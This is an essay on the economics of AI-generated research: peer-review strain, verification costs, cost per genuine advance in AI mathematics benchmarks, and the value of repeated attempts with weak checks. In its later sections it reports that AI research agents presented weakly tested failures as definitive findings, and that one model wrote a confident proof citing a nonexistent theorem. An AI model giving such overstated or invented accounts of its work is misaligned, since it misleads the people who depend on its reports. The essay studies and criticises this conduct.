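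Referees give weight to reputation. Kuhle cites a 2022 experiment by Huber and colleagues, who sent referees a paper by a Nobel laureate and a junior colleague. 23% of referees recommended rejection when only the laureate's name appeared, compared with 48% when the paper was anonymous and 65% when only the junior author's name appeared. The experiment supports the model's assumption that readers use reputation, but it doesn't test whether they use it more when papers take less effort to write.

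Briggs observes in *As AI Lowers the Cost of Research* that most academics already choose what to read by brand, meaning the journal, the university or the professor's name. He compares this to stopping at McDonald's on a road trip. Travelers know what quality to expect, even if the food isn't excellent, and investigating every unfamiliar restaurant would take more effort than the meal is worth.

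The comparison works only while the brand's quality stays the same. In Kuhle's model, reputations are fixed and accurate, and he suggests they may come from work published before the flood of AI papers. If an author with such a reputation starts publishing careless AI-written papers, readers who no longer check that author won't find out.

### Submissions and reviewers

The model's main assumption is that attention doesn't grow when the number of papers does. Submissions are certainly growing. *The Verification Bottleneck* (Achim, 2026) reports that Elsevier, the largest scientific publisher, received about 3.5 million articles in 2024 and more than 4.2 million in 2025. Submissions to the preprint server arXiv rose by 14% in 2025, to 284,486. For comparison, Achim cites an estimate that the number of scientific publications grew by about 4% to 6% a year for much of the twentieth century.

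Springer Nature received 3.1 million submissions in 2025, up more than 30% from 2024, and published 539,000 primary research articles (*Springer Nature’s 2025 Annual Report shows increased impact and value*, 2026). Elsevier also continued to grow in 2026. Its submissions rose by over 20% in the first half of the year, while the number of articles it published rose by 7%, according to its parent company, RELX (*Half Year Results 2026*, 2026).

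AI explains only part of the growth. RELX's chief executive, Erik Engstrom, also credited increases in the number of researchers and in research spending, and perhaps a preference for well-known publishers among authors worried about research integrity. He expects growth to slow to the low double digits, still above the high single digits that used to be normal.

The supply of reviews has grown much more slowly. Silverchair, which runs the ScholarOne manuscript system that many journals use, reports that its pool of reviewers grew by 54% between 2018 and 2025. But reviewers have become harder to recruit. NISO's *New Report Highlights Trends and Challenges in Peer Review* (2026) cites Silverchair figures showing that invitations have more than doubled since 2018 and that the share reviewers accept fell from 43% that year to 22% in 2024. American Nurse's *The Writing Mind* reports that editors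 now send an average of 4.5 invitations to get one review, up from 2.3 in 2018.

These figures allow a rough test of Kuhle's assumption. In 2018, 100 invitations produced 43 acceptances. At the 2024 rate, 200 invitations would produce 44. If invitations had exactly doubled, reviewers would have agreed to almost the same number of reviews as in 2018, even though the pool was much larger, which would fit the assumption closely. Invitations in fact somewhat more than doubled, so the number of reviews probably rose a little.

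Reviewers were becoming harder to recruit long before AI could write papers, though AI may be making the shortage worse. Achim cites a study of six ecology and evolution journals in which the share of invitations that led to a completed review fell from about 56% in 2003 to 37% in 2015.

Conferences can sometimes expand reviewing quickly. Verma (2026) reports in *Can AI Help Fix Peer Review Instead of Breaking It?* that the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence received nearly 29,000 papers for its 2026 conference, about twice as many as the year before. The committee that oversees reviewing tripled to 28,000 members, so the number of members per paper rose by about half. This is good evidence against a strictly fixed supply of attention, but weaker evidence that the papers got better reviews, because a count of members doesn't measure their expertise or the hours they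 spent. Verma notes that already overburdened early-career researchers do much of the reviewing in academia, almost always without pay.

Some journals no longer have the capacity to review every submission. In *Manuscript rejected for lack of reviewers* (Turner, 2026), a researcher who had reviewed 13 manuscripts for one journal in six months describes how a different journal rejected a paper of theirs unread. In its rejection letter, the journal wrote that "our current reviewing capacity has not been able to keep pace" with submissions.

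### When effort stops being a signal

In Kuhle's model, when papers are easier to write, readers check a smaller share of them but no fewer papers. Achim, an economist at the University of York, gives a reason why a field might end up with less verified knowledge in total.

His model has researchers, an editor and volunteer reviewers. Researchers know how good their work is, but the editor sees only its scope, or how ambitious and extensive it is. Broad projects take more resources to produce, and good researchers have more to gain from them, so the editor can infer something about quality from scope. The editor can reserve the most valuable reviews for ambitious papers and expect that most weak researchers won't attempt one. Researchers want these reviews because a claim that survives scrutiny becomes established knowledge.

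Editors have more difficulty keeping weak researchers out when AI makes ambitious-looking papers easy to produce. Suppose a weak researcher would gain 10 units from the treatment that ambitious papers get, and each additional experiment takes effort worth 2 units. The editor can keep weak researchers out by requiring five more experiments. If AI cuts the effort to 0.2 units per experiment, the editor has to require 50. A reviewer who needs an hour to check each experiment then needs 50 hours instead of five. An editor who can spare only 20 hours for a paper can require 20 experiments, which take a weak researcher 4 units of effort. The advantage of submitting an ambitious paper then can't exceed 4 units, or weak researchers will imitate strong ones.

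Achim proves a general version of this. For any limit on reviewer time, papers eventually become so easy to produce that the editor can't preserve a given advantage for strong research. The editor has to treat strong and weak papers more alike, so reviewers spend less of their time on the papers where reviewing would establish the most. Past some level of technology, making papers easier to produce no longer increases the knowledge that a fixed amount of reviewer time can establish, and may reduce it.

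In the model, reviewers decide how much time to volunteer based on how much an average hour contributes to science. That average has dropped, so they volunteer less. In one version, if 1% more reviewer time establishes 0.5% more knowledge, their response increases a 3% loss to 4%. The decline can level off if the editor starts treating all researchers the same.

The result depends on the editor being unable to observe quality directly. If the editor could, easier production would never reduce verified knowledge in the model and might increase it. Achim cites evidence from Kusumegi and colleagues (2025) that at least one visible sign of quality is no longer reliable. More sophisticated writing was associated with a higher chance of later publication among manuscripts written without AI, but with a lower chance among AI-assisted ones. This evidence concerns prose rather than scope, so it supports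 the mechanism only indirectly. Briggs points to another lost signal, the effort a study required. A study that took an afternoon is much weaker evidence that its author thought the question important than one that took months.

The model also assumes that AI doesn't make reviewing any easier, and that reviewers care mainly about their contribution to science. The second assumption has some support, since reviewers in a survey that Achim cites named a paper's likely contribution to its field among their main reasons for agreeing to review it. Reviewers' growing reluctance fits the model, but fatigue from too many requests could also explain it. Achim doesn't estimate how cheap production must become before the decline begins, so we can't tell from the model whether any field has reached that point. A decline in verified knowledge also wouldn't necessarily leave society worse off overall,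 because cheaper research frees time and money for other things.

Readers in Kuhle's model know every author's reputation, but the editor in Achim's model knows only the paper's scope. Achim shows that reliable advance information about quality would increase verified knowledge, and an accurate reputation could provide that information. Editors who relied on reputation might avoid some of the decline Achim predicts, but newcomers would then have the trouble Kuhle predicts.

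### Work that people can't afford to check

In *Some Simple Economics of AGI*, Catalini, Hui and Wu (2026) apply similar reasoning to all work that AI can do. They compare the cost of having AI do a task with the cost of having a person verify the result. The cost of using AI falls as computing power and recorded knowledge grow. They calculate the cost of verification as the expert's wage, multiplied by the time until the result is known to be right or wrong and divided by the expert's experience.

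The delay may range from milliseconds for a programmer learning of an error to years for an investor in a new company. Catalini and colleagues count the waiting as a cost even if nobody is working, because somebody remains responsible for any mistake that hasn't been found. Experience shortens the delay by helping experts foresee the outcome, but experienced experts charge more. A check costs 50% more when done by an expert with twice the experience at three times the wage.

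They define the measurability gap as the share of tasks that AI can do for less than a person's wage, minus the share whose results people can afford to verify. Suppose AI can do eight of ten tasks cheaply and people can afford to verify five. The gap is then 30%. If AI can cheaply do four of those five, then 40% of all tasks are both cheap to automate and affordable to verify. They call this the verifiable share. Another 40% are cheap to automate but too expensive to verify. The 30% gap understates this last group because it also subtracts the one task that people can afford to verify but AI can't do cheaply.

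Companies may still use AI without verifying its work, since they keep the savings and other people bear part of the damage. Measured output is then higher than actual output. If AI companies sold a million drug hypotheses and nobody could afford to test them, the industry would look large and growing in sales figures whether or not any patient benefited.

Catalini and colleagues expect the gap to widen, partly because AI is taking over the routine work through which beginners become experts. Employment among younger workers in jobs exposed to AI has fallen by around 16%, according to a figure that their paper cites and Murray reports in *Seeing real value from AI*. This fits their prediction, but it doesn't show that too few people will be able to check AI's work in ten years. Catalini and colleagues also suggest that beginners could get some of their practice in simulations.

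Nobody has measured the gap for the economy as a whole. The forecast that it will widen assumes that human time and experience will continue to limit verification, but in parts of mathematics they already limit it much less. Volunteers certified the proof of the Riemann hypothesis in a day because software did nearly all the checking.

### If checking gets cheaper faster

The best argument against all three pessimistic conclusions is that AI can also make checking faster. In Kuhle's model, only the speed of checking relative to writing matters. If the time needed to check a paper falls by a larger proportion than the time needed to write one, readers start checking more of both the unknown authors they had been ignoring and the famous ones they had been trusting without a check.

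Kuhle gives an example with the same settings as the table. At the start, readers check papers by authors with reputations from about 35% to 82%. If the cost of writing halves and checking takes as long as before, the range narrows to 51% to 74%. But if checking takes a quarter of the time, readers can check every paper, even though authors write more of them.

Achim likewise finds that better checking technology raises both verified knowledge and the time reviewers volunteer. His proof holds the cost of production fixed, so it doesn't cover the case where the costs of production and checking both fall. He suggests that automatic checks of calculations, code and formal proofs could free experts to judge whether work is new and important.

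Checking has most clearly sped up in formal mathematics, where AI can now write in days the kind of formal proof that used to take people years. An unknown author can prove a famous theorem in Lean and have strangers confirm it. For less famous theorems, editors still need experts to decide whether the formal statement means what its author says and whether anyone will care about it.

In other fields, the effect depends on what a check involves. Briggs asks whether a claim in the social sciences is coherent, whether the researchers tested it properly and interpreted the test correctly, and whether new data would give a similar result. He expects AI to take over most of the work on the first two questions soon, because that work consists of processing existing information. The third usually requires collecting data, which AI speeds up much less. That question matters a great deal in Briggs's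 own field, political science, where published significant effects are around three times as large as those found in replications. Some claims, such as those based on annual surveys, will be easy to retest, but new field experiments and drug trials will still be slow.

A faster check can also be less accurate. In a footnote, Kuhle considers checks that miss some errors, so the reader sometimes pays for a check and still suffers the damage. If a result has a 50% chance of being right, and V is again 1 and D is 2, a perfect check that costs 0.2 is worth 0.3 on average. A check that costs only 0.02 but misses 40% of errors is worth 0.08. Switching to it would save 90% of the cost of checking but lose almost three quarters of the benefit. Readers should then ignore any result with less than about a 46% chance of being right, up from 20%, so unknown authors would have more trouble getting read.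 An AI referee that tends to overlook the same errors as the author could easily miss 40% of them.

AI also creates checking work for people who write with it. In a 2026 survey that Achim cites, 46% of the scientists who said AI saved them time spent more than a quarter of that time checking its output. If authors check the output well, readers have less to check, but readers can't see how carefully an author checked.

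The charity could benefit from cheaper checks even if trials cost as much as ever. If AI cut the price of analyzing hospital records from $50,000 to $5,000 without making the analysis less reliable, the analysis would be worth buying for hypotheses with as little as a 0.25% chance of being sound, down from 2.5%. The trustees could then consider far more ideas, but they would still need a hypothesis with at least a 50% chance of being sound before paying $1 million for a trial.

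## What a genuine advance costs

AI companies usually charge by the token, the run or the document, but a buyer who wants genuine advances needs to know the cost per genuine advance. This is all spending on attempts and checks, including failures, divided by the number of genuine advances. An attempt is one run of an AI system on a research question.

Let g be the average cost of an attempt, a the share of attempts whose output goes to human checkers, k the cost of a human check, and y the share of attempts that prove to be genuine advances. An average attempt costs g for computing and a × k for checking, and it takes 1/y attempts to get one genuine advance. There are also fixed costs F, such as building the agent, which the buyer has to spread over all N genuine advances:

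```
cost per genuine advance = (g + a × k) / y + F / N
```

### The Erdős problems at invented prices

This example applies the formula to the counts from Google DeepMind's study of 700 Erdős problems, with invented prices of $100 per attempt and $500 per human check. The 700 attempts would cost $70,000. Aletheia's verifier passed 212 answers to the mathematicians, and checking those would cost $106,000. Only four results seem to be new, so the total of $176,000 works out to $44,000 per new result.

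In the formula, a is 30.3% and y is 0.57%. Each attempt costs $100 for computing and about $151 for checking, and it takes 175 attempts to produce one new result. The table leaves out fixed costs and changes one assumption at a time.

| Change | Total cost | Results counted | Cost of each |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | $176,000 | 4 | $44,000 |
| Count every correct answer to Erdős's questions | $176,000 | 13 | $13,538 |
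| One of the four turns out to be old | $176,000 | 3 | $58,667 |
| Computing is free | $106,000 | 4 | $26,500 |
| A human check costs $5,000 | $1,130,000 | 4 | $282,500 |
| People check only the 63 technically correct answers | $101,500 | 4 | $25,375 |

A company that counted all 13 solutions could truthfully advertise a cost of $13,538 each, although nine were already in the literature. The third row shows how sensitive the main figure is to the literature search. If one more solution turns up in an old paper, the cost of each remaining result rises by a third with no additional spending.

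Checking costs more than computing whenever a × k is greater than g, which here means a check costs more than about $330. Cheaper computing then helps less than cheaper checking. Halving the price of an attempt would cut the total by 20%, while halving the price of a check would cut it by 30%. If computing were free, each new result would still cost $26,500.

The last row assumes that an automatic filter, such as a requirement for formal proofs, rejects the flawed and ambiguous answers before anyone reads them. If the filter cost nothing, it would save slightly more than free computing would. The buyer could pay up to $351 to filter each of the 212 answers and still break even.

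A filter can be worth using even if it loses some right answers. Suppose a $50,000 analysis of hospital records could settle whether any one of the charity's 40 hypotheses is sound. Each hypothesis cost $1,250 to produce, and 5% are sound. Analyzing all 40 would bring the cost of each sound hypothesis to $1,025,000. If the trustees first use the AI check from the earlier example, they need to analyze only 23% of the hypotheses. They lose a fifth of the sound ones, so y falls from 5% to 4%, but each sound hypothesis they find costs only $318,750 plus the small cost of the AI check.

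### First Proof's second batch

Measured costs that include failed attempts are rare. The best come from the second batch of First Proof, the test built on unpublished problems. For the first batch, the organizers posted ten problems in February 2026 and let anyone try them for a week. According to the Harvard Mathematics Department's *First Proof’s second batch of math problems test AI*, some solutions were nearly impossible to vet, and it could be hard to tell how much the AI had done without human help. For the second batch, the organizers ran every system themselves.

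In *First Proof Second Batch* (Abouzaid, Srivastava and colleagues, 2026), mathematicians contributed problems that had come up in their own research, each with a proof of at most eight pages that had never appeared in public. Another expert checked each human proof, and the contributors recorded in advance how new and how difficult they thought it was. The organizers also let several leading models try each problem for up to 30 minutes. None solved any of the final ten, so the set is harder than a random sample of such problems.

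Four systems took part. One was OpenAI's ChatGPT 5.5 Pro, which received a single prompt for each problem. The other three were harnesses that academic teams built around commercial models. ProofCouncil, from ETH Zurich and Aarhus University, mainly used ChatGPT 5.5 Pro but could also call models from Google and Anthropic. The UCLA Moonshot Harness, whose leaders include Terence Tao, used ChatGPT 5.5 Pro, and Princeton's Momus used Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro. Each system had 24 hours and no human help. Together they returned 39 of 40 possible solutions, because errors on OpenAI's side stopped ProofCouncil from answering problem 6.

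Thirty mathematicians, three for each problem, met at Harvard for two days in June to grade the solutions. Two or three mathematicians read each solution without knowing which system had written it, because the organizers had replaced the systems' names with animal names. They could call a solution essentially flawless, ask for minor or major revisions, or reject it. A mathematical gap counted as minor if the referee would trust an expert to fix it without a second review. A correct and comprehensible proof received at least "minor revisions", however bad its writing or citations. The top two grades counted as a pass.

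The table gives the editors' final decisions and the computing bills. The last column shows each bill, including the cost of failed attempts, divided by the number of passes.

| System | Essentially flawless | Minor revisions | Major revisions | Rejected | Computing cost | Cost per pass |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ProofCouncil | 2 | 4 | 1 | 2 | $3,186 | $531 |
| UCLA Moonshot | 1 | 4 | 1 | 4 | $4,799 | $960 |
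| ChatGPT 5.5 Pro | 2 | 3 | 1 | 4 | $117 | $23 |
| Momus | 0 | 1 | 0 | 9 | $1,014 | $1,014 |

Seven of the ten problems had a passing answer from at least one system. The organizers estimated Momus's cost from list prices, and its team reported that a technical fault had corrupted part of its run. Some grades were close calls, and Scientific American's *AI scores a ‘C–’ on its hardest math test yet* credits ChatGPT with four to five problems and ProofCouncil with six or seven. ChatGPT's cost per pass would be $29 with four passes, and ProofCouncil's would be $455 with seven.

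### What the extra money bought

The UCLA harness and plain ChatGPT passed the same five problems, although the harness cost 41 times as much. ProofCouncil did pass more problems than ChatGPT. On the nine problems that both answered, ProofCouncil passed six for $3,186 and ChatGPT passed four for $106, so the two additional passes cost $1,540 each. A buyer deciding whether to pay for ProofCouncil should use that figure rather than its average of $531 per pass.

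One of the additional passes was on problem 5, about an equation for a randomly disturbed system. ProofCouncil's proof cost $313, used a different approach from the human proof and established a stronger intermediate result. The contributors had needed four to five weeks. Even $1,540 may be a good price if only an expensive system can solve the problem a buyer cares about.

ProofCouncil spent 61% of its money on the three problems where it failed. The largest single bill was $951 for problem 4, on which no system made substantial progress. Its cost per pass was $531 counting all attempts, but $207 counting only the successful ones. Its failed attempts cost about three times as much on average as its successful ones, probably because the harness kept working when it was stuck. ChatGPT's failed attempts cost about the same as its successful ones.

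A failure that costs little can still take an expert to detect. ChatGPT's attempt at problem 4 cost $10. It cited a theorem from an earlier paper by Larry Guth, who contributed the problem, and easily deduced the answer from that theorem. The paper contains no such theorem. All three referees noticed, but a buyer outside the field would have seen a short, confidently worded proof that cited a leading expert.

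The computing costs don't include the referees' time. If each of the 30 referees had charged $500 a day, another invented price, two days of grading would have cost $30,000, or $769 for each of the 39 solutions. A pass would then have cost $1,562 from ChatGPT, $1,685 from ProofCouncil and $2,498 from the UCLA harness. ProofCouncil's cost per pass was 23 times ChatGPT's for computing alone, but it is only 8% higher with grading included. When experts will read every answer anyway, a more expensive system is worth buying if it is right even slightly more often.

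Some passes also needed more work before anyone could publish them. Three systems passed on problem 2 by adapting a recent paper by Richard Schwartz, and the referees found that none gave him proper credit. Repairing a near miss can take longer. ProofCouncil's answer to problem 10 cost $673 to compute, and one referee estimated that an expert would need two days to a week to repair it. If the expert's time cost $500 a day, five days of repairs would cost $2,500.

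Comparing these costs with a mathematician's salary can mislead, because the mathematician may also have had to find the question. Joshua Greene and Duncan McCoy put four to five months of serious effort into the work behind problem 6, and ChatGPT produced an essentially flawless proof for $11. But Greene and McCoy had been working on a larger conjecture and had to discover that this statement was true and worth proving. ChatGPT was given the finished statement and told to prove it.

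These estimates are rough because they rest on ten problems and one run per system. The contributors also knew that every problem had a short solution. Nobody knows that about an open problem, so y will usually be lower in real research. But systems are improving quickly. In October, ProofCouncil solved nine of the ten problems in the third batch. If its bill had stayed at $3,186, each solved problem would have cost $354.

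### OpenAI's 4,000 problems

OpenAI's October release is the largest test of AI on problems thought to be open. The company said it had given its model about 4,000 problems (TechSpot, *OpenAI publishes 722 AI-generated math papers as researchers challenge its closed model*, 2026). Most results came from a single prompt to a single agent (Dent, *OpenAI just posted hundreds more results on major math problems*, 2026). The manuscripts cover 372 problems, or 9.3% of those tried. By OpenAI's count, the model fully solved 63% of the 372 and settled special cases of another 27% (Leech, Fraser and Grietzer, *On mass-produced math*, 2026). It therefore fully solved about 234 problems, or 5.9% of those tried.

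The published counts differ, partly because the collection changed. OpenAI posted 722 manuscripts on October 6 and withdrew three the next day, so Eigner and colleagues, writing in November, count 719. Retraction Watch's *OpenAI withdraws three preprints a day after releasing 722 manuscripts* (2026) explains that two of the three withdrawn manuscripts relied on a construction that the sign error had invalidated.

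Leech and colleagues reported on October 10 that 42% of the results had a complete formal proof, and in November Eigner and colleagues reported about the same share for the main results. Kevin Buzzard, also in November, counted papers instead of results and put the share with Lean code at about 45%. OpenAI warns in its repository that "some of the unformalized results could have issues".

OpenAI's *Sharing AI progress in mathematics* states that the average result used about as much computing as three hours of ChatGPT Pro thinking. Leech and colleagues convert this to between 1 and 20 million tokens, or $100 to $1,000, and stress that the estimate is very rough. OpenAI doesn't say whether the average includes the computing spent on the roughly 3,600 problems on which the model made no reported progress. If it does, the estimate covers the full computing cost of a result.

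If the cost per result excludes failed attempts, the full cost is much higher. If each failed attempt used as much computing as an average successful one, the 4,000 attempts cost between $400,000 and $4 million in total. The cost per success then depends on what counts as a success.

| What counts as a success | Number | Computing cost of each |
|---|---|---|
| Any progress that OpenAI reported | 372 | $1,100 to $10,800 |
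| A full solution, by OpenAI's count | About 234 | $1,700 to $17,100 |
| A result with a complete formal proof | About 156 | $2,600 to $25,600 |

None of these figures is yet a cost per genuine advance, because somebody still has to confirm that each result is new and answers the intended question. When Leech and colleagues wrote, nobody had confirmed that the formal statements matched the original problems. At $500 a manuscript, checking all 722 would have cost $361,000, almost as much as the low estimate for the computing. But $500 is far too low for many of them, since one proof runs to 199 pages.

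The failed attempts may also have cost more than the successful ones. If they cost three times as much, as ProofCouncil's did, the computing cost of a result in the first row would rise to between $3,000 and $30,000. They could instead have cost less, if the model stopped early on problems it couldn't solve.

The average is also a poor guide to the most important results. The 199-page paper proved that the zeta function has no zeros in the outer quarter of the strip where the Riemann hypothesis was still undecided. Earlier work had ruled out zeros only in a thin, narrowing sliver of that strip. The new result came with a formal proof. OpenAI says the result did not come from the standard procedure, and Leech and colleagues infer that it took far more than three hours of computing. A result of that importance would probably cost more than $1,000.

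Some results in the release depend on others. One 62-page paper addresses a version of Hilbert's tenth problem, which asks whether an algorithm can tell which equations have solutions in fractions. Its proof uses two other new results from the release, neither of which had been confirmed when Leech and colleagues wrote. A single error can therefore eliminate several successes at once, as the sign error did, and raise the cost of each remaining one.

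### What published costs leave out

OpenAI published an even lower figure in the summer of 2026, when it announced solutions to ten problems. *Ten advances in mathematics and theoretical computer science* puts the total cost of the tokens needed to find the solutions at roughly $2,000, or $200 per problem. The figure uses the rates for one OpenAI model, Sol, although an internal version of another, Astra, did the work. It excludes the later work, in which people used the model to prepare the manuscripts and the model wrote formal proofs. As described, it also excludes attempts at problems the model failed to solve.

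The Mastodon user theHigherGeometer (2026) quoted a blog's report that OpenAI had tried "something like 500 problems" to get the ten solutions. Nobody has confirmed this. If it is true, and a failed attempt cost the same $200 as a successful one, the total was $100,000, or $10,000 per solution, which is fifty times the figure the announcement implies.

In his essay on the goals of mathematics, Tao writes that much of the public evidence about AI's abilities suffers from severe reporting bias because "successes are announced and failures are not". Developers often do not disclose how many attempts they made, how much computing they used, how much people helped, or how far the problem overlapped with earlier literature. One system might solve 10 problems out of 20 and another 10 out of 500, and their announcements could look identical.

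A developer who counts every attempt in the final test can still easily leave out earlier runs. Silicon Reckoner's *The Future of Math Research in the Age of AI* quotes OpenAI's account of its entry in First Proof's first batch, in which staff "sometimes suggested retrying strategies that appeared fruitful in earlier attempts". Somebody had to pay for those earlier attempts and read them well enough to see which strategies were promising. If ten exploratory runs and a successful eleventh cost $100 each, the solution cost $1,100 in computing, not $100.

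Staff time can easily cost more than computing. Some entries in that first batch appear to have come from weeklong dialogues that mathematicians checked. At $500 a day, a mathematician's five-day week costs $2,500, more than the entire ChatGPT bill for the second batch. People also choose the problems, write the prompts, search for earlier publications and prepare the papers. A charity that has to hire mathematicians will count this work as a cost of the result, though a developer that already employs them may not.

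Training the model is a fixed cost, and dividing it among results is partly arbitrary. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a model cost $500 million to train and mathematical research makes up 0.1% of its use. The research's share of the training cost would be $500,000. Spread over 234 solutions, that adds about $2,100 to each, or about $210 if the model goes on to solve ten times as many problems. The share matters to a government or company deciding whether to train another model, but someone deciding whether to run one more attempt can ignore it because the training money is already spent.

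How to count energy depends on whose costs are being measured. The price a customer pays for tokens normally covers the electricity and part of the cost of training, so adding either one would count it twice. But a developer that runs its own internal model pays no market price, and using another model's rates may overstate or understate what the computing cost. A company may also sell tokens at a loss to attract customers, which makes the buyer's cost lower than the total cost to everyone involved. Both figures may leave out pollution from generating the electricity.

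A full disclosure would list the questions, fixed before the first run, and the number of attempts at each. It would give the computing used for failures as well as successes, and name the model, the prices and the date. It would include the prompts, any hints from staff and the hours staff spent. It would also report how many outputs people checked, how long this took, what they rejected and who searched for earlier publications. It would keep a dated record of corrections and withdrawals, and list fixed costs separately so that readers could divide them as they chose.

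The second batch of First Proof came close to this standard. Its organizers published the prompts, the code, the logs, the referees' reports and the cost of nearly every attempt, including the failures. OpenAI's October release met part of the standard by giving the approximate number of problems tried, an average figure for computing, and a public history of withdrawals. But according to Leech and colleagues, only ten of the proofs came with their prompts and a summary of the model's attempts.

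A company may have good reasons to keep some of this private, since logs can reveal how an unreleased model works. The number of attempts reveals much less, and a buyer who can get only one more figure should usually ask for it. A quoted cost of $200 per solution could mean a real cost of $200 or $10,000, depending on how many attempts were made.

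## When computing without a result is waste

In First Proof's second batch, ProofCouncil spent 61% of its money on three problems it failed to solve. The failures raised its cost per solution, but they weren't necessarily a waste, because an attempt can be worth funding even if it is likely to fail, and a failure can be informative.

### Three kinds of failed attempt

Some failed attempts rule something out. If hospital records show that patients on a certain blood-pressure drug decline as fast as other patients, the charity and anyone else working on the disease can drop that drug.

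Other attempts establish nothing but were good bets. A $300 attempt with a 10% chance of solving a problem worth $10,000 is worth $1,000 on average, so it is a sensible purchase even when it fails.

An attempt is waste from the start only if no result could have changed anyone's mind. If the trustees will fund a trial regardless of the next AI report's findings, ordering the report wastes their money, even if it is entirely accurate.

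Failing a test is strong evidence against an idea only if the idea would probably have passed had it been right. Suppose an idea has a 30% chance of being right, and 5% of wrong ideas pass the test. If 90% of right ideas pass, a failure lowers the chance to about 4%. If only 20% of right ideas pass, a failure lowers it only to about 27%.

AI agents can draw strong conclusions from weak tests. Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026), in *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, gave agents the central questions of two unpublished papers. For each question, an agent had six days, $3,000 of model use and additional money for experiments. Researchers who had worked on the original papers then reviewed the agents' papers and rejected both. The agents had done nearly all the engineering without help, but they tried promising ideas on small or artificial datasets, dropped them when they failed,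 and presented the failures as findings. One reviewer objected that an agent had concluded that no useful signal existed inside a model after testing only a few. Two papers are a small sample, and newer models may do better. Still, a buyer who reads that an idea "does not work" should ask how likely the test was to detect an idea that did.

### What another run is worth

The value of information is the amount by which a buyer can expect to do better by deciding after seeing a result:

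```
value of information = average gain from deciding after the result
                       − gain from the best decision available now
```

Information is worth buying if this value is higher than its price. If every possible result would lead to the same decision, the value is zero.

Suppose again that a sound hypothesis is worth $2 million to the charity's patients, and that only a $1 million trial can settle whether it is sound. A hypothesis that has passed two independent checks has a 46% chance of being sound. That is slightly too low to justify the trial, so the trustees would drop it. A pharmacist now offers a third independent check, which the hypothesis has a 47.4% chance of passing. If it passes, its chance of being sound rises to 77%, and the trial is worth $542,000 on average after its cost. If it fails, the trustees drop it as they would have anyway. The pharmacist's check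 is worth 47.4% of $542,000, or about $257,000.

The trustees can use the same reasoning to decide whether to spend another $50,000 on 40 more hypotheses. If they haven't checked the first 40, a second batch with the same hit rate adds nothing for now, because the next hypothesis they check is just as likely to be sound without it.

If the trustees have finished with the first batch, the value of a second run depends on their checks. With three independent checks, about 1.02 of the 2 sound hypotheses in the new batch would pass all three, along with 0.30 of the 38 unsound ones. Trials of these would cost about $1.33 million and bring patients about $2.05 million in benefits, so the run would be worth about $720,000, less its price and the cost of the checks. But if the three checks share all their errors, no hypothesis has more than a 17% chance of being sound, no trial is justified, and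 the run is worthless. It is also worthless if nobody will pay for the trials. The trustees should find the checks and a funder before they buy more hypotheses.

### More attempts with a weak check

The charity could respond to a weak check by buying ten times as many hypotheses or by finding a check with a tenth of the false passes. The table compares the results. The last column assumes that following up each pass costs $50,000.

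| Hypotheses | False-pass rate | Sound ones that pass | Unsound ones that pass | Pass value | Cost of following up |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 40 | 20% | 1.6 | 7.6 | 17% | $460,000 |
| 400 | 20% | 16 | 76 | 17% | $4.6 million |
| 40 | 2% | 1.6 | 0.76 | 68% | $118,000 |

The larger batch contains more sound hypotheses, which helps a buyer who can afford to follow up 92 passes. But a pass is no more likely to be sound than one from the smaller batch, and checking costs ten times as much.

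Computer scientists have studied a similar problem in repeated sampling, in which a model tries a question again and again until an answer passes a check. *The Limits of Inference Scaling Through Resampling* (Stroebl, Kapoor and Narayanan, 2024) used short programming tasks, with each task's standard tests as the check. A much larger set of tests then showed which of the passing programs were correct. One program that was meant to pick out the positive numbers in a list also turned decimals into whole numbers, but it passed because the standard tests contained only whole numbers. With some weaker models, so many of the passing programs were wrong that even unlimited attempts could not match a single attempt by GPT-4o, a leading model at the time.

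Stroebl and colleagues also gave each correct program a value of 1 and subtracted a penalty for each false pass. With a penalty of 4, the best number of attempts was five or fewer for all four models they examined, even if computing was free. With a high enough penalty, it was zero.

More attempts can make accepted answers less reliable because questions differ in difficulty. Suppose a check passes every right answer and 5% of wrong ones. On an easy question that the model gets right half the time, an answer passes after about two attempts on average and is 95% likely to be right. On a hard question that the model gets right 1% of the time, an answer passes after about 17 attempts on average and is only 17% likely to be right. An answer that passes only after many attempts is probably for a hard question, so it deserves less trust.

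In *Mining or Synthesis?* (Rao, Yu and colleagues, 2026), people who re-examined a model's accepted answers to mathematics problems judged a larger share wrong when the model had needed more attempts: 28% after two attempts, 35% after three or four, and 49% after five to eight. An AI judge put the last figure at only 24%.

Later work distinguishes the chance that at least one attempt is right from the chance that the check selects a right one. In *Sample, Mix, or Verify?* (Iyengar, 2026), a small model with enough attempts produced at least one right answer to 98% of a set of mathematics problems, but its most common answer was right only about 43% of the time.

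Even a few random mistakes by the check greatly reduce accuracy. *Prompt Dominance and Asymmetric Verifier Costs*, a 2026 experiment, tested a small model on school mathematics. When a perfect check chose among 32 attempts at each question, 77% of the chosen answers were right. Reversing 10% of the check's verdicts at random lowered this to 53%.

Adding more AI judges helps only on some questions. On one mathematics test, Iyengar found that a third of the wrong answers were each accepted by at least six of eight judges, and that a majority vote of nine judgments accepted slightly more wrong answers than a single judgment. On a set of science questions, nine judgments raised the success rate by up to 4.8 percentage points. *Shrinking the Generation-Verification Gap with Weak Verifiers* (2025) reports better results from combining many weak checkers into one score. When Iyengar used that score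 to choose answers, the results were very good on the mathematics test but worse than a single judge's on the science questions.

A check can also become weaker when the model improves. In Iyengar's data, standard programming tests passed 1.5% of the wrong programs from an old, weak model, but 31% of those from GPT-4o. A program that passed was still more likely to be correct if it came from GPT-4o, because GPT-4o wrote fewer wrong programs. But a buyer who switches to a better model should measure again how often the check passes wrong answers.

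In a long run, an agent may build on its own earlier results, so one false result that passes the verifier can lead to more. Liu compares the buildup of false lemmas to an attack that overloads a computer with junk requests, and recommends also giving the verifier more computing. A formal proof checker such as Lean almost never passes an invalid proof, so if the formal statement is correct, more attempts raise the chance of a sound result.

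### When to stop

The simplest stopping rule is a budget fixed in advance. It keeps sponsors from continuing a project just because they have already spent a lot on it, since that spending doesn't change what the next attempt is worth. It also limits how long an agent can keep trying until it gets lucky. *Identical Runs, Different Results* (2026) found that AI coding agents improved a program's score by 0.0280 on data from the year they used for tuning, but by only 0.0092 on later data. Keeping the best of three attempts instead of making only one added 0.0081 on the tuning year's data and 0.0022 on the later data.

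An agent should not aim to spend its whole budget. The agents that Kirgis and colleagues tested abandoned their most ambitious ideas within ten hours and left more than half their model budget unspent. Spending the rest on the same weak approach would not have helped.

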